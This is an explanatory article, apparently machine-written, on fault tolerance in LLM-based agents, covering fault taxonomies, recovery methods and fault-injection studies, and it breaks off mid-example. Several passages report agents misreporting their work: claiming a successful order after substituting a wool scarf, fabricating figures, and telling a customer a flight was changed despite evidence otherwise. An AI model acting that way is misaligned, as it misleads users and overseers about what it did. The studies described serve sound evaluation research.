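# Fault tolerance in LLM-based agents: kinds of fault and how agents respond to them

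## What a fault is, and where an agent can go wrong

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct service while part of it has gone wrong. The idea dates from the first electronic computers, whose components were so unreliable that builders duplicated circuits and compared the outputs, or triplicated them and took a vote, as Avižienis, Laprie and Randell recount in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*.

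An agent is a newer kind of system with the same need. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. The model works towards a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Agents write software, search databases and send messages, and they run into locked files, missing facts and services that are down. These are ordinary breakdowns, which are a separate subject from deliberate attacks on agents.

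### The agent loop

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database. At the start of April, the owner asks an agent to total the sales for March, leaving out refunds, and email the figure to the accountant.

The model produces only text, so it cannot open a database or send mail itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out these actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the owner's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a program such as a database, a file system or a web service. Here the first tool call would probably be a query for all the March orders. The harness runs the query, appends the rows to the prompt and sends everything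 back to the model. The model works out the total, perhaps with a calculator tool, and requests an email. The mail program confirms that the message was sent, and the harness appends the confirmation to the prompt. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, in this case with a closing message.

All of this follows some plan, in this case to query, add and then send. The model may write the plan down at the start (Codex has a tool for keeping one), or the plan may exist only in the order of the calls.

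Each pass makes the prompt longer because Codex resends the whole conversation. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process in one step, including its own output. When a conversation gets close to that limit, the harness replaces the older part with something shorter, usually a summary. Anthropic's guide to its agent software, *How the agent loop works*, warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, so an instruction like "Leave out refunds" could be lost.

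### Five places for trouble

The plan can be impossible to carry out. For example, the agent may plan to read the total from a table of monthly figures that the shop has never kept, or to send the email before calculating the total.

Information can be missing, false or contradictory from the start. For example, the owner may never have mentioned refunds, so the agent has to guess, or the database may hold two tables of March orders that disagree.

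A memory fault occurs when the system loses something it should have kept from earlier steps or sessions. If the accountant's address was in a note from last month and the note is gone, the agent can have the correct total but be unable to send it. Context faults are closely related, but they are caused by too much text. Several hundred orders with long delivery comments can fill the context window, so that the owner's instructions are summarized or dropped from the prompt.

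Finally, the tool call can go wrong. The agent may pick the wrong tool or misspell a parameter, or it may send a correct request to a database that is down.

Researchers classify these faults in different ways. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide the faults inside a single agent into planning, memory, reasoning and action, and count an overfull context as a memory fault. They add a second group for systems with several cooperating agents, covering badly defined roles, flawed instructions and misdirected messages. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts faults by whether they appear in a run's reasoning, control flow (moving between steps, and stopping) or action. Faults can also lie in the software around the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) catalogues these defects, including some that make an agent skip tasks, repeat actions or lose track of its progress.

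Any way of dividing faults into kinds leaves some overlap. For example, a query result with half its rows missing is a tool fault when it arrives and false information one step later.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", which are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech. Their definitions largely follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service that the user receives departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

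Say the shop's query tool returns at most 500 rows and gives no notice when it cuts a result short. January and February each had fewer than 500 orders, so the limit did no harm. In the 2004 vocabulary, the fault was dormant. March has 740 orders, so the fault becomes active. The agent receives only 500 rows, adds them up and gets $61,300 instead of the true total of $92,500. That wrong figure in the conversation is the error. The failure occurs when the email reaches the accountant, because until then nobody outside the system has received anything wrong.

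Errors often don't lead to that. The agent might happen to ask the database how many March orders there are, see 740 and fetch the rest. Or the owner might only have wanted to know whether March passed $50,000, and the wrong total still gives the right answer.

The chain also continues outwards. The missing rows are a failure of the query tool for the company that makes it, but an external fault for the agent. If the accountant copies the figure into a tax return, the agent's failure becomes a fault in the accountant's work. One can also trace the chain backwards, asking why 500 rows and why the programmer chose that number. Avižienis and colleagues say that the concept of a fault exists to stop this regress, and that the stopping point depends on who is looking. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) stops at the tool call and counts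 a server's failure as an external fault for the agent, whatever went wrong inside the server.

An error is the wrong state itself, not the "error message" that signals something is wrong, and it can exist without any message.

### Explicit and silent faults

An explicit fault comes with a signal that the agent only has to read. For example, if another program is writing to the shop's database, the query may return the text "database is locked". A silent fault produces output that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, as with the 500 rows.

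Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes the same distinction but calls the faults loud and quiet. Loud faults include a timeout, a tool that has disappeared and a renamed parameter. A quiet fault is a value of the right type and shape with the wrong content, such as a list missing an item. *AgentCheck* (2026) lists further ways data can be defective without an error code: the value is out of date, two tools contradict each other, the result answers a different question, or the result is empty.

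Older texts use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output. The harness can easily make that kind of fault explicit by writing "timeout" into the conversation after waiting thirty seconds. The tool could make the row limit explicit just as easily by adding the line "500 of 740 rows shown". So whether a fault is silent depends partly on what the builders of the tool and the harness thought to report.

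### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault goes away on its own. A permanent fault lasts until somebody changes something outside the agent, for instance by giving its account permission to read the orders. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts, as when a server becomes overloaded every few minutes and refuses requests. A fault's persistence is independent of its visibility, and any combination of the two could occur in the shop's job.

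| | Explicit | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Another program locks the database for a second, and the query returns an error | The query runs during an import and returns only the orders loaded so far |
| Intermittent | An overloaded server rejects queries in bursts | One of two copies of the database lacks a week of orders, and some queries go to that copy |
| Permanent | The agent's account has no permission to read the orders | The tool cuts every result at 500 rows without notice |

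The right response depends heavily on the kind of fault. Retrying makes sense when a database is locked but is useless when a permission is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) includes both kinds of fault in its test environment. Its transient faults clear with probability one half on each retry, so the chance that *n* retries all fail is (1/2)^*n*, or one in eight after three. Its persistent faults never clear, so the agent has to find another tool, find other data or report that the information is unavailable.

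The error message doesn't always show whether a fault is temporary or permanent. A refused connection may mean a momentary problem or a server that has been shut down permanently. Often the only way to learn how long a fault lasts is to try again.

### Detection, masking and recovery

Conventional fault tolerance mostly works in two stages, detection and recovery. In detection, a mechanism signals that a state is wrong, for example when a timer runs out, a program exits with an error code, or a checksum does not match. Recovery then turns the wrong state into one without detected errors.

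In backward recovery, the system returns to a checkpoint, a state it saved before the error, and continues from there. If the harness saved the conversation just before the query, it can discard a garbled result and run the query again. This works well against transient faults, but it doesn't help with the row limit because the query returns the same 500 rows.

Recovery can also move the system forwards to a new state. For example, the agent can keep its 500 rows, request the other 240 and add them to the total. Forward recovery requires more understanding than going back, because it involves working out what is missing.

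This repair removes the wrong total, but the row limit is still there and can produce another in the next busy month. Avižienis and colleagues therefore separate handling the error from handling the fault. Handling the fault means finding the cause, isolating the faulty part, and switching to a spare or sharing its work among the parts that still function.

Going back is also limited because a checkpoint restores the agent's own state but not the outside world. If the harness rolls back to a point before the agent emailed the accountant, the accountant still has the email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that agent frameworks often don't track which outside effects have already happened, so a restored agent may have no record of sending the email.

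Masking skips the detection stage. The system always uses enough redundancy to produce the right result even when one part is wrong. For example, three copies of the database answer each query, and the harness passes on the majority answer. This conveniently hides a faulty copy from the agent, but it also means that spare copies can fail one after another without anyone noticing, until none are left. Practical systems therefore usually combine masking with detection.

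Redundancy also helps only if the copies don't share the fault. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate and independent computers make the same computation, preferably by different methods. Using different methods matters here because three models that each add up the same 500 rows will all get $61,300, even if that total is wrong.

### Why a false sentence gets through

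Now suppose the agent writes a false sentence into its own conversation: "Total March sales, all orders included, were $61,300." No conventional alarm goes off, because the sentence arrives on time, it is valid text, no program has crashed, and a checksum would confirm that every character is intact.

The 2004 dependability taxonomy already has a class of content failures alongside timing failures, and it calls an error latent if it is present but undetected. Detecting one requires a standard to compare the output with, such as a specification, a second computation or a rule about permissible values. Engineers can write down that standard for a lot of conventional software, but this is much harder for a sentence in English. A program can check that $61,300 is a number, but if it adds up the rows in the conversation again, it will confirm the wrong total because those rows are incomplete.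 Catching the mistake would require knowing that "all orders" means 740 orders, and that fact is in the database rather than the conversation.

Jia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that much of the state in a system of language-model agents is the meaning of a conversation, whereas components of an ordinary distributed system exchange messages in rigid formats. A hallucinated fact or a misread instruction can therefore travel through the system without raising an exception. Wang and colleagues make a related point about storage. An integrity check shows that an item has not changed since the system saved it, but whether the item is true depends on where it came from and what it means.

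Every fault-tolerant design rests on an assumption about how its parts fail, and many designs assume that a faulty part stops. When parts fail in a way the design didn't assume, Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of failure mode coverage. A language model with incomplete data may well stop and report the problem, but it may also produce a fluent sentence, which the harness will put into the next prompt for the model to read along with everything else.

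### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a running system to see how the system responds. It is faster than waiting for faults to occur, and it makes their effects easier to identify. Hardware and software engineers used it long before agents existed, partly to estimate how often a protective mechanism works when a fault occurs. With agents, experimenters usually inject faults between the harness and the tool. Iannillo and colleagues put a small program there that reads each tool call, checks whether a fault is due, then delays, drops or alters the exchange, and records what it did. Kaynar and colleagues create some real faults, for example by removing a file's read permission so that the operating system refuses access. Jia and colleagues instead alter the agents' prompts, outputs and message routes, which lets them inject a bad plan, a lost memory or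 a malformed tool call. Because experimenters know what they injected and when, they can compare the run with a fault-free run of the same task and trace any restoring, ignoring or failing from the moment of injection. However, if the agent never makes the call that carries the fault, the run gives no evidence about tolerance. The injected faults are also only as realistic as the experimenter's idea of what goes wrong in practice.

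## How responses to faults are classified

Comparing a faulted run with a fault-free one shows whether the agent still finished the task, but not how. Suppose the shop's query tool again returns 500 of 740 orders, but the agent emails the correct total. It may have noticed the gap and fetched the missing rows, or it may have taken the total from another table without noticing the gap. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read the log and label what the agent did.

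Jia and colleagues published a detailed set of names for responses to faults in February 2026. They injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems and catalogued the responses they found in the logs.

### Three systems and fifteen faults

MetaGPT writes code. Its agents have different roles, work in a fixed sequence, and can all read earlier messages in a shared pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One of its agents checks the answers and starts another round of criticism and revision if it finds a discrepancy. Camel has two agents, one playing a user and the other an assistant. In this experiment, they shop in a simulated online store.

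Jia and colleagues ran each system with a stronger model, GPT-5, and a weaker one, DeepSeek-V3. Without faults, the systems solved these shares of their tasks in a single attempt:

| System | Tasks | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 programming problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 shopping tasks | 37.8% | 33.0% |

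The injector introduces some faults before the run starts by changing the prompts, either the user's request or the standing instructions that give an agent its role. Other faults enter during the run, when a program intercepts an agent's output and rewrites it before it reaches a tool or another agent. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, makes the changes that have to make sense as text, and ordinary code makes the rest, such as deleting old messages. For communication faults, code redirects or repeats messages without changing their content.

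| Fault | What the injector does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that cannot be carried out | Adds a tool that does not exist, or tasks that wait for each other | MetaGPT, Table-Critic |
| Critical information loss | Removes a constraint or parameter from a plan | All three |
| Memory loss | Deletes early messages, or messages from a particular agent | MetaGPT |
| Context overflow | Compresses the context so far that history is missing | MetaGPT |
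| Hallucination | Replaces a verified fact with a plausible false one | MetaGPT, Camel |
| Wrong tool | Swaps the intended tool for a similar one | All three |
| Wrong parameter value | Changes a value but keeps its type | MetaGPT, Camel |
| Wrong call format | Breaks the syntax of the tool call | All three |
| Unclear role | Merges two roles, such as developer and tester | All three |
| Blind trust | Tells an agent to accept another agent's output as absolute truth | All three |
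| Contradictory instructions | Adds a requirement that conflicts with the rest | All three |
| Vague instructions | Replaces concrete terms with general ones | All three |
| Message cycle | Sends messages back to their sender | MetaGPT |
| Message storm | Delivers the same message many times | MetaGPT |
| Misdirected broadcast | Sends messages to unrelated agents | MetaGPT |

MetaGPT could receive all 15 faults, Camel nine and Table-Critic eight. The other faults did not fit the architecture or output formats of Camel and Table-Critic. For example, only MetaGPT has a communication module in which messages can fail to reach the intended agent. The results on memory loss and context overflow therefore come only from MetaGPT, doing one kind of work.

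The boundaries between the faults are a little unclear. Jia and colleagues list critical information loss as a planning fault and inject it into plans, but they discuss its results under memory. The three tool faults are all mistakes in the agent's own request, so the 15 faults don't include a database that is down or returns half its rows. Kaynar and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't control how long a fault lasts.

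### From logs to labels

Jia and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories as they read the material, instead of starting with a list of possible responses. Four of them independently read logs for each fault and labelled what the agents did, what they communicated and how they made decisions. They then merged labels that meant the same thing, split those that were too broad and dropped those they couldn't tell apart, until the set stopped changing. GPT-5 labelled the rest of the logs using the finished labels, with definitions and examples.

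One example involves a wrong parameter value. A user asks for a silk scarf and the agent requests one, but the fault injector changes the request to wool socks. The shop's tool replies that it cannot find any. In one version, a second agent checks the request against what the user wanted, and the system orders the silk scarf. This response is labelled "Coordinate repair with other agents". In the other version, the agent assumes that wool socks are out of stock, orders a wool scarf and tells the user it has successfully ordered a scarf. This response is labelled "Respond to the error but ultimately fail".

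### Restoring, ignoring and failing

Most labels apply to only one fault or a few, so responses to different faults, such as a lost message and a bad plan, are hard to compare. Sorting the responses into three broader groups makes this easier. An agent restores if it repairs the fault or replaces what was lost. It ignores the fault if it continues without a repair, either by working around the faulty part or by not noticing the fault. It fails if it takes no corrective action and the fault stops it, or if it reacts but doesn't overcome the fault. Jia and colleagues do not use these groups, so the grouping in the following table is an interpretation of their labels, which are slightly reworded.

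| Fault | Restoring | Ignoring | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Detects the conflict and asks for clarification | Does not notice the conflict, or disregards it | Detects the conflict but has no way to ask |
| Vague instructions | Notices the vagueness and asks the user | Does not notice, or notices and guesses | Notices but has no way to ask |
| Blind trust | Judges the information independently and corrects it | Makes no judgment of its own | Judges independently, but the correction fails |
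| Message storm | The system filters out the duplicates | Duplicates get through and change nothing | Duplicates get through and cause abnormal behaviour |

The other faults are classified in the same way. When a plan can't be carried out, Table-Critic restores it by finding the error in a round of criticism and correcting the plan, whereas MetaGPT fails if the bad plan halts the whole sequence. A later agent in MetaGPT can restore missing information from the message pool. MetaGPT handles an overfull context with a fixed rule. An agent can repair a hallucination by comparing the doubtful statement with the original task or by looking at the web page again, but an agent that builds on the hallucination is ignoring it. To restore after a tool fault, an agent usually reads the error message and writes a new call.

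Some labels could go in either of two groups. An agent that notices a vague instruction but has no way to ask about it may continue on an assumption, in which case it has ignored the fault rather than failed. Jia and colleagues mark "No corrective behavior" as a failure for plan faults but leave it unmarked for context and tool faults. An agent that takes no corrective action may still finish the task, so the label alone doesn't show whether the agent failed.

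Even the judgment that an agent missed something can be debatable. In another illustration, a user wants a function that takes 10% off orders over $100, and the injector adds that the discount must not exceed $5. Jia and colleagues regard these requirements as contradictory, since 10% of such an order is always more than $10, and they count an agent that caps the discount at $5 as having failed to identify the conflict. But a programmer could reasonably read the second requirement as a cap, in which case the code is correct, though the 10% rate would never apply. The preferred response is to ask the user which rule to change, as a careful programmer probably would.

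### Tiers of tolerance

Jia and colleagues group the responses in a different way, by where the tolerance comes from. They distinguish four tiers:

- Mechanism: the structure of the system, such as a loop of criticism and revision, a vote between agents or a redundant path.
- Rule: fixed logic in the program, such as code that removes duplicate messages.
- Prompt: instructions that define roles and guide agents through unusual cases.
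- Reasoning: the model's own ability to notice a contradiction, infer missing context or resolve a conflict.

A response can succeed in one tier and fail in another. An agent that detects contradictory instructions succeeds in the reasoning tier, but the mechanism tier fails if the system gives the agent no way to ask the user about them. In cases of blind trust, an agent may succeed in the prompt tier by keeping to its role and judging independently, yet still fail to see what is wrong with the information.

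Mechanisms are hard to distinguish from rules. Jia and colleagues give format validation as an example of programmed logic, but later classify syntax parsers and automatic retries, which are also fixed code, as mechanisms. When a system recovers through part of its normal process, such as a critic that reviews every answer, the recovery seems to count as a mechanism, because the definition of mechanism includes critique loops.

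The scheme has no tier for outside information. When an agent asks the user or looks at a web page again, the scheme records this as a behaviour and credits whatever made it possible. This choice is defensible, but it hides whether the agent checked the information it restored, which matters in practice. An agent can restore a lost address by reasoning or by looking it up, but only looking it up checks the address against a source.

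### Four rates and their denominators

Jia and colleagues measure tolerance with four rates. The robustness score measures the outcome for the whole system, and the other three measure what happened before that outcome.

- Robustness score = tasks solved with the fault ÷ tasks solved without it
- Occurrence rate = runs with at least one fault-tolerant response ÷ all runs with an injected fault
- Local success rate = runs in which the response corrected the fault ÷ runs with a response
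- Final success rate = runs with a response that also finished the task ÷ runs with a response

MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 has a robustness score of 43.84% when the plan can't be carried out. Without faults, the system solved 89.0% of its 164 tasks, or 146. The score is consistent with the system still solving 64 of those 146 tasks (64 ÷ 146 = 43.84%) and failing the other 82. The 18 tasks it couldn't solve without faults don't count toward the score.

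This denominator, the number of tasks solved without faults, keeps a weak system from looking fragile merely because it is weak, but it can also make a weaker system look more robust than a stronger one. With unclear roles, Camel scores 61.05% with GPT-5 and 69.88% with DeepSeek-V3. These scores match 58 of the 95 tasks it solved without faults using GPT-5 and 58 of the 83 it solved using DeepSeek-V3. Camel apparently finished the same number of tasks with both models, and its score is higher with DeepSeek-V3 because it had solved fewer tasks without faults.

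Chance also affects the score, because language models are random enough that a system may solve a task once and fail it the next time without any fault. Kraishan tested six models on other tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Matching the end state exactly is stricter than solving the task, so this figure doesn't apply directly to MetaGPT or Camel. But Jia and colleagues ran each task only once without faults, so some of the losses they attribute to a fault are probably ordinary variation.

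The other three rates need careful reading because they don't all use the same denominator. For example, out of 100 runs with an injected fault, the system responds in 85, corrects the fault in all 85, and finishes the task in 52 of those 85.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 85 ÷ 100 | 85% |
| Local success | 85 ÷ 85 | 100% |
| Final success | 52 ÷ 85 | 61% |

The local and final success rates both exclude the 15 runs in which nothing responded, so a local success rate of 100% doesn't mean complete protection. Across all 100 injections, the system responded and finished the task in only 52% of runs. The total share of finished tasks could be anywhere from 52% to 67%, depending on how many of the 15 excluded runs came out right without a response. In the other 33 runs, the system repaired the immediate error but didn't finish the task, perhaps because the agent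 had lost other context.

The occurrence rate is meant to measure whether a system detects a fault, but it can't do this for faults in an agent's standing instructions. Jia and colleagues report an occurrence rate of 100% for prompt-level tolerance under blind trust, reasoning that changing a prompt always triggers a prompt-level response. Yet the final success rate for the same fault is zero in MetaGPT and Camel, because the agents accept whatever they receive.

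### Harmless ignoring and honest stopping

The final success rate can exceed the local one because a system can sometimes finish a task without fixing the fault. In one set of runs with unclear roles, Camel corrected none of the faults and still finished 70% of the tasks. Ignoring a fault can be a good response if the faulty part doesn't matter much.

Sometimes a fault doesn't affect the task. Iannillo and colleagues describe a task about icons that succeeded because the injected faults never touched the tool calls it required. Working around a fault that does affect the task is more of an achievement. *MASIF* (2026), which sorts the ways that multi-agent systems absorb faults into six patterns, includes a run in which an agent's algebra led to an impossible equation. The agent wrote a program to search for the answer instead and got it right, but never went back to the mistake in the algebra.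 In another *MASIF* run, a browser returned geographically inconsistent claims and the agent carried them into its later reasoning. Neither agent repaired the fault, but the first had noticed that something was wrong and the second had not.

So "ignoring" describes how an agent responds to a fault but gives little indication of the damage. Overlooking the shop's 240 missing orders may or may not do harm, depending on what the owner needs the total for.

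Failing has the opposite problem, because it groups outcomes that a user would value very differently. Suppose the agent's account has no permission to read the orders, and nobody is available to grant it. The agent can report that it couldn't obtain the March total, or it can make up a figure. Neither response gets the accountant a correct figure, so both count as failing. But reporting the problem is clearly better, and it may be the best possible response if the agent has no other way to get the data.

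Kaynar and colleagues deal with this by grading final answers as correct, fabricated (asserting wrong or unsupported values) or honest failures. Honest failures also include runs that state no result or produce no answer, so an agent that runs out of steps without answering gets the same grade as one that explains which file it couldn't open. Still, the scheme separates the wool scarf from an admission that the silk one was unavailable, which the label "Respond to the error but ultimately fail" does not.

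*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats stopping as a form of recovery. It divides recovery into routes that continue the task (retrying, rolling back, resuming and replanning) and routes that withhold further action (halting, or passing the problem to someone else). A system may have a sound saved state and still have no valid way to continue from it. On this view, an honest stop in the right circumstances is a success for the recovery system, even though the task is unfinished. When comparing experiments, it is more practical to count the stop as a failure, because the user still lacks the result, and to record separately whether it was honest.

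Grading rules can also be too strict. Iannillo and colleagues found runs in which a server denied access and the agent answered from its own knowledge. The rules took off points for not using the tool, although giving up on a tool that refuses every request is arguably sensible. The quality of the answer is a separate question, and a fair grade would have to depend on whether the agent told the user where the answer came from.

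### How far judges agree

Since somebody has to assign the labels, their value depends on whether two judges would assign the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when there are few categories, because judges are then more likely to agree by chance.

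Jia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between GPT-5's labels and human labels on held-out logs. Kraishan reports a kappa of only 0.47 between a model's labels and one person's on 100 runs, though the task looks easier. The model read a tool call, its result and the agent's next message, then decided whether the agent had shown no reaction, acknowledged a problem, or noticed something odd and explained it away. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the person decided the agent had acknowledged the problem and the model decided it had explained the problem away.

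Kraishan then reduced the coding to two categories, according to whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judges agreed on 85.9% of the cases both had coded, and kappa rose to 0.69. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because it corrects for chance, which these figures imply would produce agreement on a little over half the cases. Kraishan bases the study's conclusions only on the two-way coding.

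Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into behavioural categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The models chose the same category for 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58. The same models also compared each run's final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. They agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that experimenters should prefer graded answers to behaviour labels.

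These numbers measure different things, so the higher number for the MAS-FIRE labels doesn't rank them above the others. Kaynar and colleagues compared two models, Kraishan compared a model with one person, and Jia and colleagues compared a model with the people whose categories and examples it had received. Jia and colleagues' judge also knew which fault to look for if it used the labels for that fault, whereas Kraishan kept the judge from knowing whether there was any fault. A high kappa shows only that judges apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are the right ones or that an agent's words reveal what made it change course.

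Hiding the fault from the judge makes sense because an agent's reaction after an injected fault isn't necessarily a reaction to that fault. Kraishan's judge also coded runs without injected faults, and found the agent reporting a problem in 26.8% of them. Most of these findings may not be the judge's mistakes, since the test environments produce errors of their own, such as a failed login. The occurrence rate in MAS-FIRE has no such baseline, because its denominator contains only runs with injected faults.

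Graded answers are more reliable than response labels but can't replace them entirely, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent repaired the fault, worked around it or never depended on the faulty part. In the rest of the evidence, it makes sense to trust outcome rates more than response labels, and to trust a label more when it names a visible event, such as a second tool call, than when it requires guessing what the agent noticed.

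### What an injection test can prove

An agent that relies on a false tool result may have overlooked evidence against it, or it may never have seen any. The two cases need different remedies. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish them, using customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

The clearest case is an airline agent that asks a tool to change a reservation. The injector blocks the change, so the reservation still shows the old flight, but the tool reports success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before rereading the reservation, when it has no evidence that the change failed. In another, it rereads the reservation first and tells the customer the same thing despite the evidence that it is false.

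He and colleagues formalize this with two steps in a run. *T*ₛ is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, and *T*ₑ is the step by which it has received enough evidence to refute the false version. The evidence is early if *T*ₑ comes before *T*ₛ, late if it comes after, and absent if it never arrives. They included a case in the test only after showing that ordinary tool calls could reveal the truth before the agent used the false fact, so whether an agent received the evidence depended on its own choices.

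Across five models, 141 runs with the blocked reservation change were suitable for the main analysis. The agent relied on the false success report in 101 of them. In 17 of those runs it had already seen evidence that the report was false, in 27 it saw the evidence afterwards, and in 57 it never saw it. Agents therefore adopted the fault in 72% of runs, but only 17 runs support the claim that they did so despite evidence to the contrary.

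The differences between models are even larger. DeepSeek-V4-pro relied on the false report in every run and never looked at the reservation, either before or afterwards. GPT-5.6-luna saw the evidence early in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek-V4-pro's runs therefore show that it failed to check, but not how it would respond to a contradiction it had seen.

An agent's apparent tolerance of this fault can depend heavily on small details of the interface. When He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without a cue that had prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs with early evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. The number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

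Agents sometimes still rely on false data when they can see evidence against it. Another injected fault changed the return date of a trip so that it conflicted with the outward flight in the same record. The contradiction was visible from the start, but the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. When the fault was a false payment type, the evidence also arrived together with the error, and the agents relied on the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

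He et al. also object to calling everything that follows a fault "recovery". They distinguish preventing the first mistake, later revising a false belief, and repairing the effects of the mistake. Among the agents that relied on the blocked reservation change, 26 of the 27 that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. Of the 17 that saw it early and relied on the report anyway, 14 still endorsed it. The late group revised its statements more often, but it hadn't prevented the mistake, and revising a statement doesn't by itself correct the customer's reservation.

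People who had precise definitions found such events easy to judge. Three reviewers independently examined 120 runs, and their agreement on whether the agent had adopted the fault was 0.97 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges. Automated judges did much worse. A language model that read the run without a description of the fault found 56% of the adoptions, and one that had the description found 83%. The model with the description identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly reported an adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had encountered the fault but not relied on it.

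## A plan that cannot be carried out

A plan can be impossible from the start, or a step in a sound plan can become impossible later. If the shop's agent plans to read the March total from a table that doesn't exist, comparing the plan with the list of tools and tables would catch the error before any step runs. If the agent plans to query the orders instead, the plan is sound until the query tool goes out of service, and the agent only finds that out when the call fails.

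### Plans that are wrong from the start

Jia and colleagues injected plans that were impossible because they contained circular steps, required missing tools, relied on an agent that didn't exist, or put the steps in an order that couldn't work.

These plans did a lot of damage in MetaGPT, which writes code. Its robustness score, the share of tasks it could otherwise solve that it still solved, was 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3 and rose only to 55.90% with GPT-5, the stronger model. Table-Critic scored over 89% with both models. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how work moves through the two systems.

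Suppose MetaGPT has to write a function that totals a list of orders without the refunds. A sound plan removes the refunds and then adds up the rest, but the injector makes each step wait for the other. The plan moves on to the agent that writes the code, and the pipeline has no stage that sends it back. Four things can happen:

- The agent takes the plan literally, neither step can start, and the whole sequence halts. Nothing has corrected the plan.
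- The agent notices the circle and tries to fix it, but the resulting function doesn't work. It has reacted and failed.
- The agent drops the impossible condition and writes the function anyway. It has ignored the faulty part, which would probably be fine for a function this small.
- The agent finds the original request in the shared message pool and puts the steps back in order. It has restored the plan.

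Jia and colleagues think GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 because a stronger model makes more of the history in that pool.

Suppose Table-Critic has to find which region sold the most, and its plan calls for a ranking tool that doesn't exist. The agent that produces the answer may skip the ranking and name the first region in the table. MetaGPT would pass this mistake straight to the next agent, but Table-Critic's checking agent can catch it and start a revision, which can restore the plan that the first agent ignored. The run fails only if the checking agent accepts a bad answer or the revisions miss the problem.

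This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares two systems that do different work. A plan for reading a table may be easier to reconstruct than a plan for a program. A cleaner test would run the same tasks through MetaGPT with and without a critic. Still, MetaGPT's tasks weren't too hard for GPT-5, which solved nearly all of them when there were no faults.

Agents also make bad plans when no fault is injected, often because they plan before they have seen the environment. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) let web agents revise their plans after exploring, and one round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals they completed. However, the new plans looked less like human ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched a human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0%, so a plan that looks sensible to a person may still not fit the website.

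### When a sound plan loses a step

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond when a function they try is disabled but the question can always be answered another way. It has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Each question has at least two solutions, typically a single function that does the whole job and a combination of smaller functions that gives the same result. The test disables whichever useful function the agent tries first and returns an error message telling it to try a different one. The functions have meaningless names such as `function_987`, so the agent has to search their descriptions, at most nine at a time.

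| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current agents, but the reasons they failed are more informative. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues put the functions directly into the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy with only three to choose from. With 81 functions, its accuracy fell below 40% again. So the error message was clear enough, and much of the difficulty was in finding the other route among the irrelevant functions.

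Workarounds that needed more calls weren't generally harder. Llama 3.3 did better when the workaround needed several calls (49.5%) than when it needed one (30.0%). Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families mostly answered more questions, but the fault still lowered their accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that resilience increased with size.

In another test, every useful function was removed to see whether agents would recognise that no solution was left. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. On the solvable questions, wrong answers took more turns than right ones. This suggests that persistence rarely helps, though the same pattern would appear if harder questions took more turns and led to more wrong answers.

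### Replanning step by step

In one successful recovery, Qwen 2.5 had to find the employees who report to a manager called Shelley, along with their salaries.

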